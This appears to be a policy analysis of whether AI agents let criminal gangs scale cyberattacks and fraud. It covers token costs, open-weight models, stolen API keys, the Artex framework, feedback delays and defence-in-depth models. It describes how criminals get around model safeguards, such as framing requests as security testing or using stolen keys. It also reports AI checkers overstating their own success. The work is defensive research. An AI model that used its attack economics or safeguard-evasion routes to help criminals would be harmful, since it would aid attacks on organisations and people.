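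A criminal who wants one particular victim may not care about the cost per success. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. At that price, a success costs $33 in the table's first row and about $1,600 in its third. If criminals can get compute that cheaply, both amounts are far below the $22 million ransom in the Change Healthcare attack. Spending more compute on one rich target can be very profitable even though the returns diminish steeply.

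The criminal could also aim several copies at the same target. McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed token budget among ten runs and counted a success if any run solved the task. For standalone questions in medicine and other expert fields, this raised success by 28 and 19 points over a single long run. For software and mathematics tasks, in which the agent used tools over many steps, the gain was only 3 to 6 points and appeared only near the largest budgets. On the mathematics tasks, several of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. They did not make this comparison for cyber tasks, but a network attack also consists of many dependent steps, so splitting the tokens among ten copies would probably help little there either.

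Running copies of an AI in parallel does save time. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compared parallel attempts at competitive programming problems with a single attempt that the model kept refining. At 160,000 tokens, the parallel attempts solved about 45% of the problems, while the refined attempt solved about 49% but took longer. Combining the two methods worked best. An attacker racing to use a flaw before victims fix it might accept a slightly lower success rate to finish sooner.

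### Better models and more copies

A better model can bring much larger gains than extra compute. With the same 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed almost six times as many steps of The Last Ones as GPT-4o had 18 months earlier. Using ten times as many tokens increased progress by at most 59%.

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, while GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. If Sol has no chance of solving it, running a million copies would not help. AISI cautions that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so its chance may be small rather than zero. But even with a one-in-a-thousand chance, Sol would need a thousand attempts, on average, to succeed once.

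On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens. On Zero Energy, the median success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and about 40% of that with GPT-6.2 Astra. Running the same model for longer, by contrast, usually makes each success more expensive. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, it is also hard to predict which new tasks a new model will be able to solve.

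Extra thinking can make up for a weaker model to some extent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, studied this trade-off on a set of difficult science questions in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. A model trained with a tenth of the compute of a larger one needed about 14 times as many tokens to match its score (1.6 million versus 111,300). Past a certain point, more tokens no longer raised a model's score, so a gang with an older model cannot always catch up by using more tokens.

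Newer models also make better use of extra tokens. AISI estimates that over the past year, the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete has grown about 60% faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An elasticity measured on one model may therefore underestimate the next model's.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. At an elasticity of 0.6, a criminal who kept the same model would need about three times as many tokens to double the length once.

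### Blind spots that copies share

Sending many copies of an AI against one target helps less if the copies fail for the same reasons. Suppose a model breaks into 30% of targets on the first attempt. If every attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, ten copies would have a 97% chance of getting into any given target at least once. If the model instead always got into the same 30% of targets and never into the rest, ten copies would still get into only 30%.

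Copies of the same model differ in what they try. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* analysed 60,000 runs by three models on software tasks. Runs of the same model often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies. Overall scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. Results on The Last Ones, a simulated network, also suggest that luck plays a part, because Mythos Preview at first took over the same network in three of ten attempts. A criminal running ten copies would need only one to succeed.

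Other results suggest that copies of a model share limits. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on Zero Energy failed. On three of the five benchmarks in McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, at least 92% of the unsuccessful runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. But this repetition happened within individual runs, and different copies might get stuck on different ideas. The small gains from ten parallel runs on software tasks are also ambiguous, because each run had only a tenth of the tokens. None of these experiments directly measures how often copies overlook the same weakness in a network.

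Copies of a model share its blind spots, which would also limit how many companies they can break into. If the model cannot get past a security product that a third of companies use, extra copies will not get into any of those companies. But a method that defeats the product may work at all of them. The number of intrusions could therefore jump when a new model appears but barely change when a gang runs more copies of the old one. Using models from several developers might help the gang, since those models probably have fewer blind spots in common.

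## Can criminals get the compute and the tools?

Criminals can now get compute and tools cheaply, so neither much limits the number of attacks on victims worth thousands of dollars to them. The cost of compute still matters when victims are poor or few attacks succeed, and most criminals can't get the most capable models for some months.

### The price of one attempt

AISI calculated the cost of a long attack in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that customers can use only through services its developer controls. The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at their developers' advertised prices. Both are Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

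Whether a criminal can afford this depends on how much a break-in earns. Suppose a gang demands $100,000 from each company it breaks into and one in five pays, so an intrusion brings in $20,000 on average. The gang covers its compute bill if its success rate is above

*break-even success rate = cost of an attempt ÷ average revenue from an intrusion*

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
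|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $85 | $46 | $1.19 |
| 1,000 attempts | $85,000 | $46,000 | $1,190 |
| 1 million attempts | $85 million | $46 million | $1.19 million |
| Break-even rate at $20,000 per intrusion | 0.43% | 0.23% | 0.006% |
| Break-even rate at $500 per intrusion | 17% | 9% | 0.24% |

The $22 million ransom in the Change Healthcare attack would have paid for about 260,000 attempts with Opus 4.6, or 18 million with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If victims pay $20,000 each, Opus 4.6 costs the attacker about 4% of ransom revenue when one attempt in ten succeeds, and over 40% when one in a hundred does. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs 40% of revenue only when the success rate falls to about one in 7,000.

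The cheap model will also fail more often. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then. On a network like Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeded at a median cost of $168, DeepSeek V4-Pro would be cheaper only if it succeeded at least once in about 140 attempts, and it may never succeed. It is much cheaper for easier work. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, AISI paid $0.28 per task with DeepSeek and $12.50 with Claude.

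Compute can also become too expensive as a gang grows, even if its first attacks were profitable. When the hypothetical gang went from 1,000 attempts a month to 100,000, it earned only $200,000 more, or about $2 for each extra attempt. If each one used 100 million tokens, the extra attempts would be profitable with DeepSeek V4-Pro but would lose a lot of money with either of the other two models. Giving up on a target after a million tokens would cut the cost of an attempt to roughly 85 cents, even with Opus 4.6.

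### Where the compute comes from

A gang can run an open-weight model on its own computers, rent servers for it, or pay a company that hosts it. *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* describes a 17-gigabyte model that runs on consumer hardware and was downloaded three million times in its first three days. According to the article, a low success rate is little protection, since an attacker can leave the model running overnight and a thousand retries cost only the electricity. Retrying helps only if the model has some chance of breaking into the target.

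The best open-weight models are far too big for a laptop. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes, about 80 times the size of the laptop model. Few criminals own machines that can run a model this large, so most would have to rent them or pay for a hosted service.

Other criminals steal their compute. An access key is a kind of password that lets software use a paid AI service, and a thief who has one can run the model at the owner's expense. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, a survey of the underground market by the security firm Rapid7, found stolen AI accounts for sale on crime forums. It also notes that a stolen key gets around restrictions tied to the criminal's own identity.

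In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes seeing this demand first-hand after setting up fake computers holding decoy cloud credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them. One operator stole 53 decoys in six days and tried each within ten seconds on the cheapest model in Amazon's AI service, probably to check that it worked. Thefts can be much larger. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack by a profit-seeking criminal who used a team of agents. Some thieves use stolen keys to run more agents, according to Amazon research that Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Pirater pour survivre*.

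Stolen compute is free to the thief, but very large amounts are probably hard to get because the owners receive the bill. A million attempts with Opus 4.6 would add $85 million to the owners' bills, and at least one of them would notice.

The remaining source is illegal resellers, who sell subscriptions to AI services advertised as answering anything. Prices range from a few dozen dollars for basic access to thousands for professional systems. Rapid7 found that most of these services repackage an existing model, and that many are short-lived or cheat their customers. In June it described the market as unstable and full of hype, but with real demand.

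Criminals' preferences seem to have changed quickly. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* quoted an analyst at the security firm Expel who said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open models required technical expertise and computing resources. By November the FBI had found that Chinese models were the most common choice on attackers' installations of Artex, a popular hacking framework. The two observations cover different groups of criminals, so the change may be smaller than it appears.

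### How far open-weight models trail

In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 on 70 short cyber tasks. On the longer cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

Kimi K3 looked weaker in tests by the British and American governments that same month. It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The American standards agency NIST reports that Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker hijack the target, in none of the 41 samples. The best models achieved it in 20 on average.

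Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and Moonshot published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same. It compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's older ones.

The easiest of the three networks, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance and runs antivirus software on every machine. Kimi took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither model solved Zero Energy. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, and none of the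 networks had active defenders.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If the failed runs on Doing Life cost as much, the cost per intrusion was about $140, less than 1% of an average return of $20,000.

These results may overstate Kimi's ability in one important skill, writing working exploits. Maier describes how Moonshot measured this skill and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. An attacker can take over a badly configured network without writing new exploits, so Kimi could match Mythos 5 on the ranges and still be worse at finding new ways to break into well-maintained software.

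Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. Until then, a gang limited to open-weight models can attack as many networks as it can pay for, but it has no model that can reliably break into a network like Zero Energy.

### What safeguards and bans change

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. They would have little need to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did not refuse any of AISI's cyber tasks.

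Safeguards on closed models still push criminals towards weaker models. The FBI found that Artex users mostly ran DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributed this to the models' abilities, low cost and lack of visible guardrails when users presented the work as security testing. Because low cost was also a reason, we can't tell how many of these criminals would have used a better closed model if it had no safeguards.

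Account bans probably hinder large operations more than small ones. A ban stops every copy that runs on the account. A gang that wants a thousand copies of a closed model must either run them on a few accounts, where heavy use will stand out, or keep opening new ones. A criminal who runs one copy now and then has a better chance of going unnoticed. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids both problems.

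Safeguards may also slow the development of open-weight models. Developers can cheaply improve a model through distillation, which means training it on a better model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because American companies block the answers it needed to learn from. This explanation fits the July results but is hard to reconcile with K3.1 Pro catching up with Mythos 5 on the ranges three months later.

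### Attack frameworks

A model also needs software that connects it to hacking tools and keeps track of a long operation. Agentic attack frameworks do this, and security firms built many of the same functions to test companies' defences legitimately. In November the NCSC warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attackers were now using such frameworks against organisations in several sectors. It had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

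The NCSC blamed the wide availability of the frameworks, along with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC said the frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run at scale. But they gave attackers no capability that a typical criminal lacked before, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC thinks ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

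This is fairly good evidence for one part of the scaling argument. If the weaknesses are old and the tools ordinary, the main obstacle for criminals was the labour of checking thousands of organisations one by one. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave criminals a foothold that agents or people could use later. But the supply of old, neglected weaknesses can shrink as organisations fix them.

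Artex was the framework that worried the NCSC most. A Chinese security engineer published it in the summer of 2026, and the FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. According to Greig (2026) in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, the FBI said some intrusions had taken under three hours to get from first targeting to privileged access, which gives an attacker an administrator's powers. The FBI also said people with minimal technical expertise could use Artex to run complex operations against several targets at once.

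Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert, gives two examples. Criminals seeking money took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT software company, the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations. Microsoft attributed the second attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, so it is not an example of crime for profit.

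The engineer denied responsibility for the crimes and took Artex off the code-sharing site GitHub in October. By then other people had copied it, and a commercial version was on sale. Researchers searching data from June to late November found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed to the internet, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Some of these belong to researchers and security testers, so the total isn't a count of criminals. But about 90% of the panels first appeared after the removal, which shows that taking down the original did little to stop the software from spreading.

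### What copying a model does not copy

A new copy of a model doesn't come with the accounts, servers, phone numbers or identity documents that a criminal operation needs, and other criminals have no reason to trust it. A gang must get all of these separately, and it can lose several of them by using them. An internet address is useless once defenders block it, and a bank or cryptocurrency exchange may close an account after the first suspicious payment.

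Hosting is probably the easiest to get. The thief in hrbrmstr's experiment needed only six rented machines in six days. Many copies of a model can share a server, but if a victim blocks that server's address, all of them lose access to that victim.

Identities are harder to get, because someone else has to accept them. Rapid7 describes a separate market in services that defeat remote identity checks with forged documents and synthetic faces. Customers use the resulting accounts for money laundering, romance scams and other fraud. Amazon found a group using Artex and live deepfakes against the checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. AI can therefore help criminals fake identities as well as break into systems, but each exchange can make its checks stricter.

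Cheaper compute matters less as these other inputs make up more of the cost. Suppose a set of accounts and servers costs $500 and lasts for 50 attempts, so that each attempt uses $10 of it. A long attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro would then cost $11.19 in total. Free compute would lower that by only 11%, while accounts and servers that lasted twice as long would lower it by 45%.

Reputation takes longest to acquire. Criminals who sell stolen data or share a ransom have no court to enforce their agreements, as the affiliate in the Change Healthcare attack found. A gang that has paid its partners for years therefore has an advantage over a newcomer with the same AI model. Even well-known names are unreliable, though. The creator of WormGPT, an AI chatbot for criminals, shut it down in 2023, but Rapid7 found that unrelated sellers still use the name for products that share none of its code.

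### What is scarce now

Until 2025, hacking skill was scarce, and AI did little to change that. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people hacking challenges and AI models from that year to help solve them. They generally struggled, and the AI help made no statistically significant difference. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes how the researchers later gave the same challenges to an agent running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. With simple instructions and little guidance, it solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These were exercises, and real networks are messier. Still, Axios reports that a lone hacker used AI to complete an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks.

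Routine hacking skill, attack software and the compute needed for ordinary targets are no longer scarce. Criminals still find it hard to get unrestricted use of the newest closed models, accounts that survive identity checks, and partners who trust them. They are also short of human attention. In a notice on 5 December, the FBI said that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so a gang with a thousand agents needs either more supervisors or agents that can work unsupervised.

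## Can copies improve without trying things on real victims?

Copies of an AI can get better at the software side of a crime without real victims, because they can test their work on their own computers. To get better at deceiving people, bargaining with them and moving money, they usually need to make real attempts, and the results take hours or weeks to arrive however fast the AI thinks.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists what would limit even an extremely intelligent AI, starting with the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at a fixed rate, people take time to reply, and many experiments build on the results of earlier ones. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce. His examples come from science, but a fraudster testing whether a new story convinces people also has to wait for them to read it.

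### How soon each step gives a result

The parts of a criminal operation differ in how quickly the attacker learns what worked, and in how much each attempt gives away.

| Part of the operation | How the attacker learns whether it worked | Typical wait | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code on one's own machine | The program works or fails | Seconds | Almost none |
| Probing a live network | The victim's systems respond | Seconds to minutes | Any attempt may set off an alarm |
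| Deceiving people by message | Recipients respond or ignore it | Hours to days | Recipients may report it |
| Negotiating a ransom | The victim pays, refuses or goes silent | Days to weeks | The victim may call in the police |
| Moving money | The money arrives, or a bank freezes it | Hours to weeks | Each transfer leaves a trail |

*Sunrise to Sunset* (2020) monitored traffic to phishing websites for a year and counted 4.8 million victims who visited them, at least 7.42% of whom entered their login details. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last, and security organisations detected it an average of nine hours after the first visit. An AI could rewrite a phishing message in seconds, but it would need hours of responses to learn whether the new version was better, and by then defenders might have found the page.

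Negotiation takes even longer. BakerHostetler (2026), an American law firm that worked on more than 1,250 security incidents in 2025, reports that victims who got 50 to 75% off the initial demand often negotiated for 20 to 60 days. A gang comparing two bargaining strategies could wait two months to learn which worked better.

### Where extra thinking pays off

AISI concluded in 2026 that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. It said only that the gains may be weaker where feedback is delayed or noisy.

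AISI's example of a task where compute doesn't help is HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points to the average score. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from the larger budget even when they told the models their score after every answer, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain why scores levelled off.

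Their results on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, are better evidence. The models could keep submitting new answers. The extra attempts raised the success rate by 9.3 percentage points when the researchers told the models only that each answer had been saved, and by 25.2 points when they told them whether it was correct. Feedback mattered less in software repair, where the agents could run the code themselves. The extra attempts there added 12.7 points without feedback and 16.0 with it.

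This comparison probably understates the value of feedback, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right. A criminal without feedback would also have to guess which answer to use. On HealthBench, models without feedback sometimes found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

McFadyen and colleagues ran the cyber tasks only with feedback, so the gains from compute apply only where an agent can tell that it has succeeded. An agent can usually tell easily whether it has logged in to a computer, but it is harder to judge whether a stolen file is worth a million dollars to its owner. We should therefore expect extra compute to help a gang more with finding software flaws than with setting ransoms.

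### Agents that misread the results

Fast feedback helps only if the agent interprets it correctly. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) studied this for Canada's National Research Council by testing six models in two scenarios on a simulated company network, where an agent had to move from one computer to others and reach protected files. At the lowest level of autonomy, an expert supplied the steps. At the second, the model devised its own steps from a stated goal. At the highest, it also had to explore the network and decide what to do as it went along.

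After each action, the same model checked the evidence to determine whether the step had succeeded. Panels of five AI judges later read the full logs and diagnosed what had limited each agent. The study reports 29 complete panels.

The checkers tended to be too optimistic. A separate AI judge rated how cautious their explanations were from 0 to 1, averaging 0.92 when they reported failure but only 0.70 when they reported success. Checkers sometimes took the fact that a program had started as proof that it was working. The judge rated the explanations, so its scores don't measure how often the verdicts were wrong.

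Planning faults were the most common problem. They were the leading diagnosis in 11 of the study's 23 complete panels for the four models with the fullest results, and tied for first in another four. Badly executed commands led in six, and failure to adapt in two. Agents often assumed without checking that they had a password or permission.

In 92 of the 115 individual judgements on these four models, the judge found that the agent had not meaningfully adapted. Some agents switched tools but kept the assumption that had caused the failure. But in one run, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned a failing method, tried another and reached its goal. If copies of an agent share their conclusions, one checker's mistake could mislead all of them.

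The study has important limits. It analysed only the best run of each model in each setting, so typical runs were probably worse. The network had no active defender, so mistakes did not get the agents caught. No human experts verified the judges' diagnoses. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on the Zero Energy range suggests the newest models make fewer of these mistakes.

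### Steps that speed cannot shorten

Some steps in an attack would take about as long even if the agent never made a mistake. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) lists several that AI can hardly speed up. Ordinary programs already scan networks automatically. Phishing has to wait for recipients, who are mostly human, to respond. Files leave a network only as fast as the connection allows, and a disk takes just as long to encrypt whether a person or an AI gives the command.

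Defenders can also slow some steps down. Lohn mentions requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting the speed of file transfers and locking accounts. Attackers also often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

Still, more thinking can sometimes reduce the amount of slow work. Suppose a gang wants to transfer a terabyte of files over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second. This takes about 22 hours, and a thousand copies of an AI sharing the connection could not do it faster. But if the AI can first pick out the most valuable 1% of the files, the transfer takes about 13 minutes.

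### Many trials at once

Suppose a gang is refining a fraud and needs three days to collect enough responses to judge each version. If each round of trials builds on the last, ten rounds take at least 30 days, however many copies of the AI the gang runs. If people used to spend two days planning each round, then by Amdahl's law even an AI that planned instantly would make the gang only about 1.7 times as fast.

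However, more copies can make each round much larger. They could write thousands of versions and test them all in the same three days. Amodei makes a similar point about biology. He thinks many, perhaps most, major discoveries do not depend on one another, so scientists can work on them at the same time.

Larger rounds can also replace some of the later ones. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI could sometimes take its ten best guesses, prepare for all of them and skip the tests. A gang could do something similar by testing combinations of choices together. Suppose it faces ten decisions with two options each, and the best choice in each depends on the earlier ones. It can settle them one at a time or several at once:

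| Decisions settled per round | Versions tested per round | Rounds | Total versions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 days |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 15 days |
| 5 | 32 | 2 | 64 | 6 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 3 days |

Settling two decisions at a time halves the wait without requiring more versions. Settling all ten at once is ten times as fast as settling them one by one but requires about 51 times as many versions, so the elasticity of speed with respect to the number of versions is roughly 0.6. With twenty decisions, the gang would have to test more than a million versions to finish in one round.

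This works only if the gang can list its options in advance. An attacker usually cannot plan in detail for what lies behind a login page before getting past it, so a break-in will tend to include some steps that must be done one after another.

Trials on people also need large samples to detect small improvements. By the usual statistical standards, telling a response rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,300 recipients for each version, and telling 1% from 1.1% takes about 160,000. To test a thousand versions for differences that small, a gang would have to contact about 160 million people in each round. It could reduce this number by dropping the worst versions early. Copies of an AI can write the messages almost for free, but they cannot supply more people to test them on, and any recipient might report the fraud.

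Copies can pool what they learn more easily than rival gangs can. Lohn expects separate attackers to be reluctant to share their methods widely, because defenders might be listening. Copies that work for one gang can share results privately and immediately. If they ran a hundred two-month negotiations in parallel, the gang would get a hundred results instead of one, but it would still have to wait two months for the first.

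### Simulations and leaked records

A gang can avoid some of the waiting by practising on something other than a real victim. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debate how much AI in general can learn this way. Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks that AI will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. He concedes that truly convincing simulations, or skills that carry over well from games to open-ended tasks, would count strongly against his view.

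Cotra, an AI researcher, also mentions that people are reluctant to be test subjects for a system that still has bugs. This hardly hinders criminals, who do not need their victims' consent. A gang can try a clumsy fraud on thousands of strangers, fail, and lose little unless someone traces it.

For software attacks, practice can be almost as useful as attacking real victims. An attacker who installs the same program as the victim can privately test an exploit on it as often as necessary. Hacking skills also seem to carry over to new networks, since GPT-6.2 Astra had presumably never seen Zero Energy before taking it over. A gang that gets a better model also gets the skills it learned in training, without having to practise on victims.

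Simulating people is harder. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small AI assistant on conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time when an ordinary model had played the user, which is no better than chance, and 58% of the time when the simulator had been trained on real conversations. In automated tests, a larger simulator produced a better assistant only if it had been trained on real conversations.

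Simulated people can also make an AI look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 AI simulators play customers of the same automated service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative, tending to give all their information at once and seldom objecting when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a scale of 0 to 100 for resemblance to real customers, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers.

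Real records do not guarantee a good simulator either. One simulator that Zhou and colleagues tested, a small model built by a method similar to that of Suh and colleagues, scored only 62.0. The records probably have to come from the kind of conversation the gang wants to practise. Neither study involved fraud, but a scam target has more reason to be suspicious than a customer does, so an overly cooperative simulator would probably mislead a scammer even more.

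Such records already exist for ransom negotiations. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) analyses 237 publicly available transcripts from 23 gangs, along with 481 incidents from the files of the police and a security firm. An AI could read all the transcripts in minutes instead of spending years conducting the negotiations.

An AI might draw the wrong lessons from the transcripts, though. For example, it might conclude that a gang should keep its victims talking, because no victim paid after an exchange of ten messages or fewer, while about 45% paid after more than 100. But victims who intend to pay have more to discuss, and in the incident files, negotiations that lasted more days were less likely to end in payment.

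Similarly, victims paid more often when the opening demand was high than when it was low and fixed. Meurs and colleagues attribute this largely to which victims reach the later stages of negotiation, rather than to the high demand itself. Records of past negotiations are therefore a poor guide to what would have happened if the gang had behaved differently. To find out, the gang would have to vary its approach with real victims and wait weeks for the results.

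## Do detection and layered defences cancel out the extra attempts?

Detection and layered defences can cancel out the extra attempts against a single well-defended organisation. A few dozen separate defences can hold off millions of attempts, as long as someone repairs whatever an attacker breaks. But when criminals attack many poorly defended organisations, the number of intrusions rises in proportion to the number of attempts until the weak targets run out.

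### Layers against independent attempts

Most security teams combine passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, restricted permissions and alarms, and an attacker has to get past all of them. This is called defence in depth. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, calculated in May 2026 how well it would work if AI greatly increased the number of attacks.

At present, mass attacks on a given target usually all succeed or all fail, because every copy of a worm tries the same trick. AI could make each attempt different, so Lohn treats the attempts as independent. If an organisation has n layers and each fails with probability p, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n. For N attempts,

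*chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N*

Lohn considers an organisation with ten layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time. About one attempt in 4,600 gets through, so five attempts have a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. Each extra layer makes success 2.3 times less likely. To keep the risk at 0.1% against a million times as many attempts, the organisation needs about 16 more layers.

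Lohn calls such increases small, which they are compared with a factor of a million, but going from 10 layers to 26 would be a big change for most companies. Lohn acknowledges that extra layers can cost money, slow systems down and annoy users. The number needed also depends on how often each layer fails. Six more layers will offset a millionfold rise in attempts if each fails only 10% of the time, but it takes 62 more if each fails 80% of the time.

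The organisation could improve its ten layers instead of adding more. Lohn's formula implies that it would have to cut each layer's failure rate from 43% to about 11%. If it did nothing, about 3,200 attempts would give an even chance of a breach.

### Attackers that learn

These figures assume that attackers learn nothing from their failures. A capable agent would remember how it got past the first firewall and use the same method next time. In Lohn's second model, an attacker who has beaten a layer doesn't have to beat it again. If each of ten layers lets through 43% of attempts, the attacker needs about 23 tries on average to get through them all, about 13 of which fail.

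| Layers | Average tries if the attacker learns nothing | Average tries if beaten layers stay beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68 | 12 |
| 10 | 4,600 | 23 |
| 20 | 21 million | 47 |

Going from 10 layers to 20 makes a breach 4,600 times as hard for an attacker that learns nothing, but only twice as hard for one that learns. So without detection, extra layers do little to stop an AI that learns and keeps trying.

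### What detection adds

Each failed attempt may set off an alarm. Defenders who catch an intruder can use their logs to see what it broke, then reset passwords, change permissions and patch software. The attacker then has to start again from the first layer.

In Lohn's main example, an organisation has 15 layers, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to beat. Defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. An attacker who fails 19 times per layer fails 285 times in all, and has about a one in 2.2 million chance of staying unnoticed throughout. Lohn concludes that even 100,000 such attackers together have less than a 5% chance of causing a breach.

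That estimate is too optimistic because it uses the average number of failures for every attacker. Some attackers will be lucky and beat a layer within a few tries, before anyone notices. When the calculation includes this variation, an attacker has about a 51% chance of beating each layer unnoticed and about a one in 22,000 chance of beating all 15. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets in is then about 99%. Keeping that chance below 5% would take about 22 layers.

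Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction. Each extra layer still roughly halves an attacker's chance, so about 21 more layers would offset a millionfold increase in attackers. Doubling the layers from 15 to 30 would cut the risk of a breach from 99% to 0.02%. Doubling the detection rate instead, or making each layer twice as hard to beat, would cut it to about 1%.

Repairing defences matters as much as detecting attacks. Lohn assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, but copies of an AI working for one gang can. If the defenders blocked each copy they caught but never worked out which layers it had beaten, the gang would need about 300 tries to beat all 15 layers and would lose about 14 copies. If the defenders instead repaired everything after each detection, all the copies would have to start again.

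### Faster attacks and quieter ones

Sometimes detection depends on how long an intruder is inside rather than on how many tries it makes. Lohn models this case too. If defenders detect intruders at a rate of λ per hour and each layer takes τ hours to beat, the chance of getting through n layers unnoticed is

*chance of staying unnoticed = e^(−λτn)*

Suppose defenders take an hour on average to detect an intruder, and each layer also takes an hour to beat. An attack on 20 layers then succeeds about twice in a billion attempts. If attackers and defenders both become ten times as fast, each attack's chance of success stays the same, but attackers can make more attempts in the same time.

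If the attacker becomes ten times as fast and the defenders don't, the attack takes two hours instead of 20, and its chance of success rises to 14%, about 66 million times the original chance. Running ten times as many attacks would cause only about ten times as many breaches. The defenders would need 200 layers to restore the original odds. In this model, the chance of success grows far more than in proportion to the attacker's speed, with an elasticity of nearly 8.

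Real attacks include steps that AI can't speed up, such as copying files over a slow connection. If such steps took up half the time at each layer, an attacker ten times as fast at the rest would still need 11 hours and would have only about a one in 60,000 chance of success. Defenders can also respond faster or slow the attacker down. Still, speed poses a different threat from extra copies, and adding a few layers does not offset that speed.

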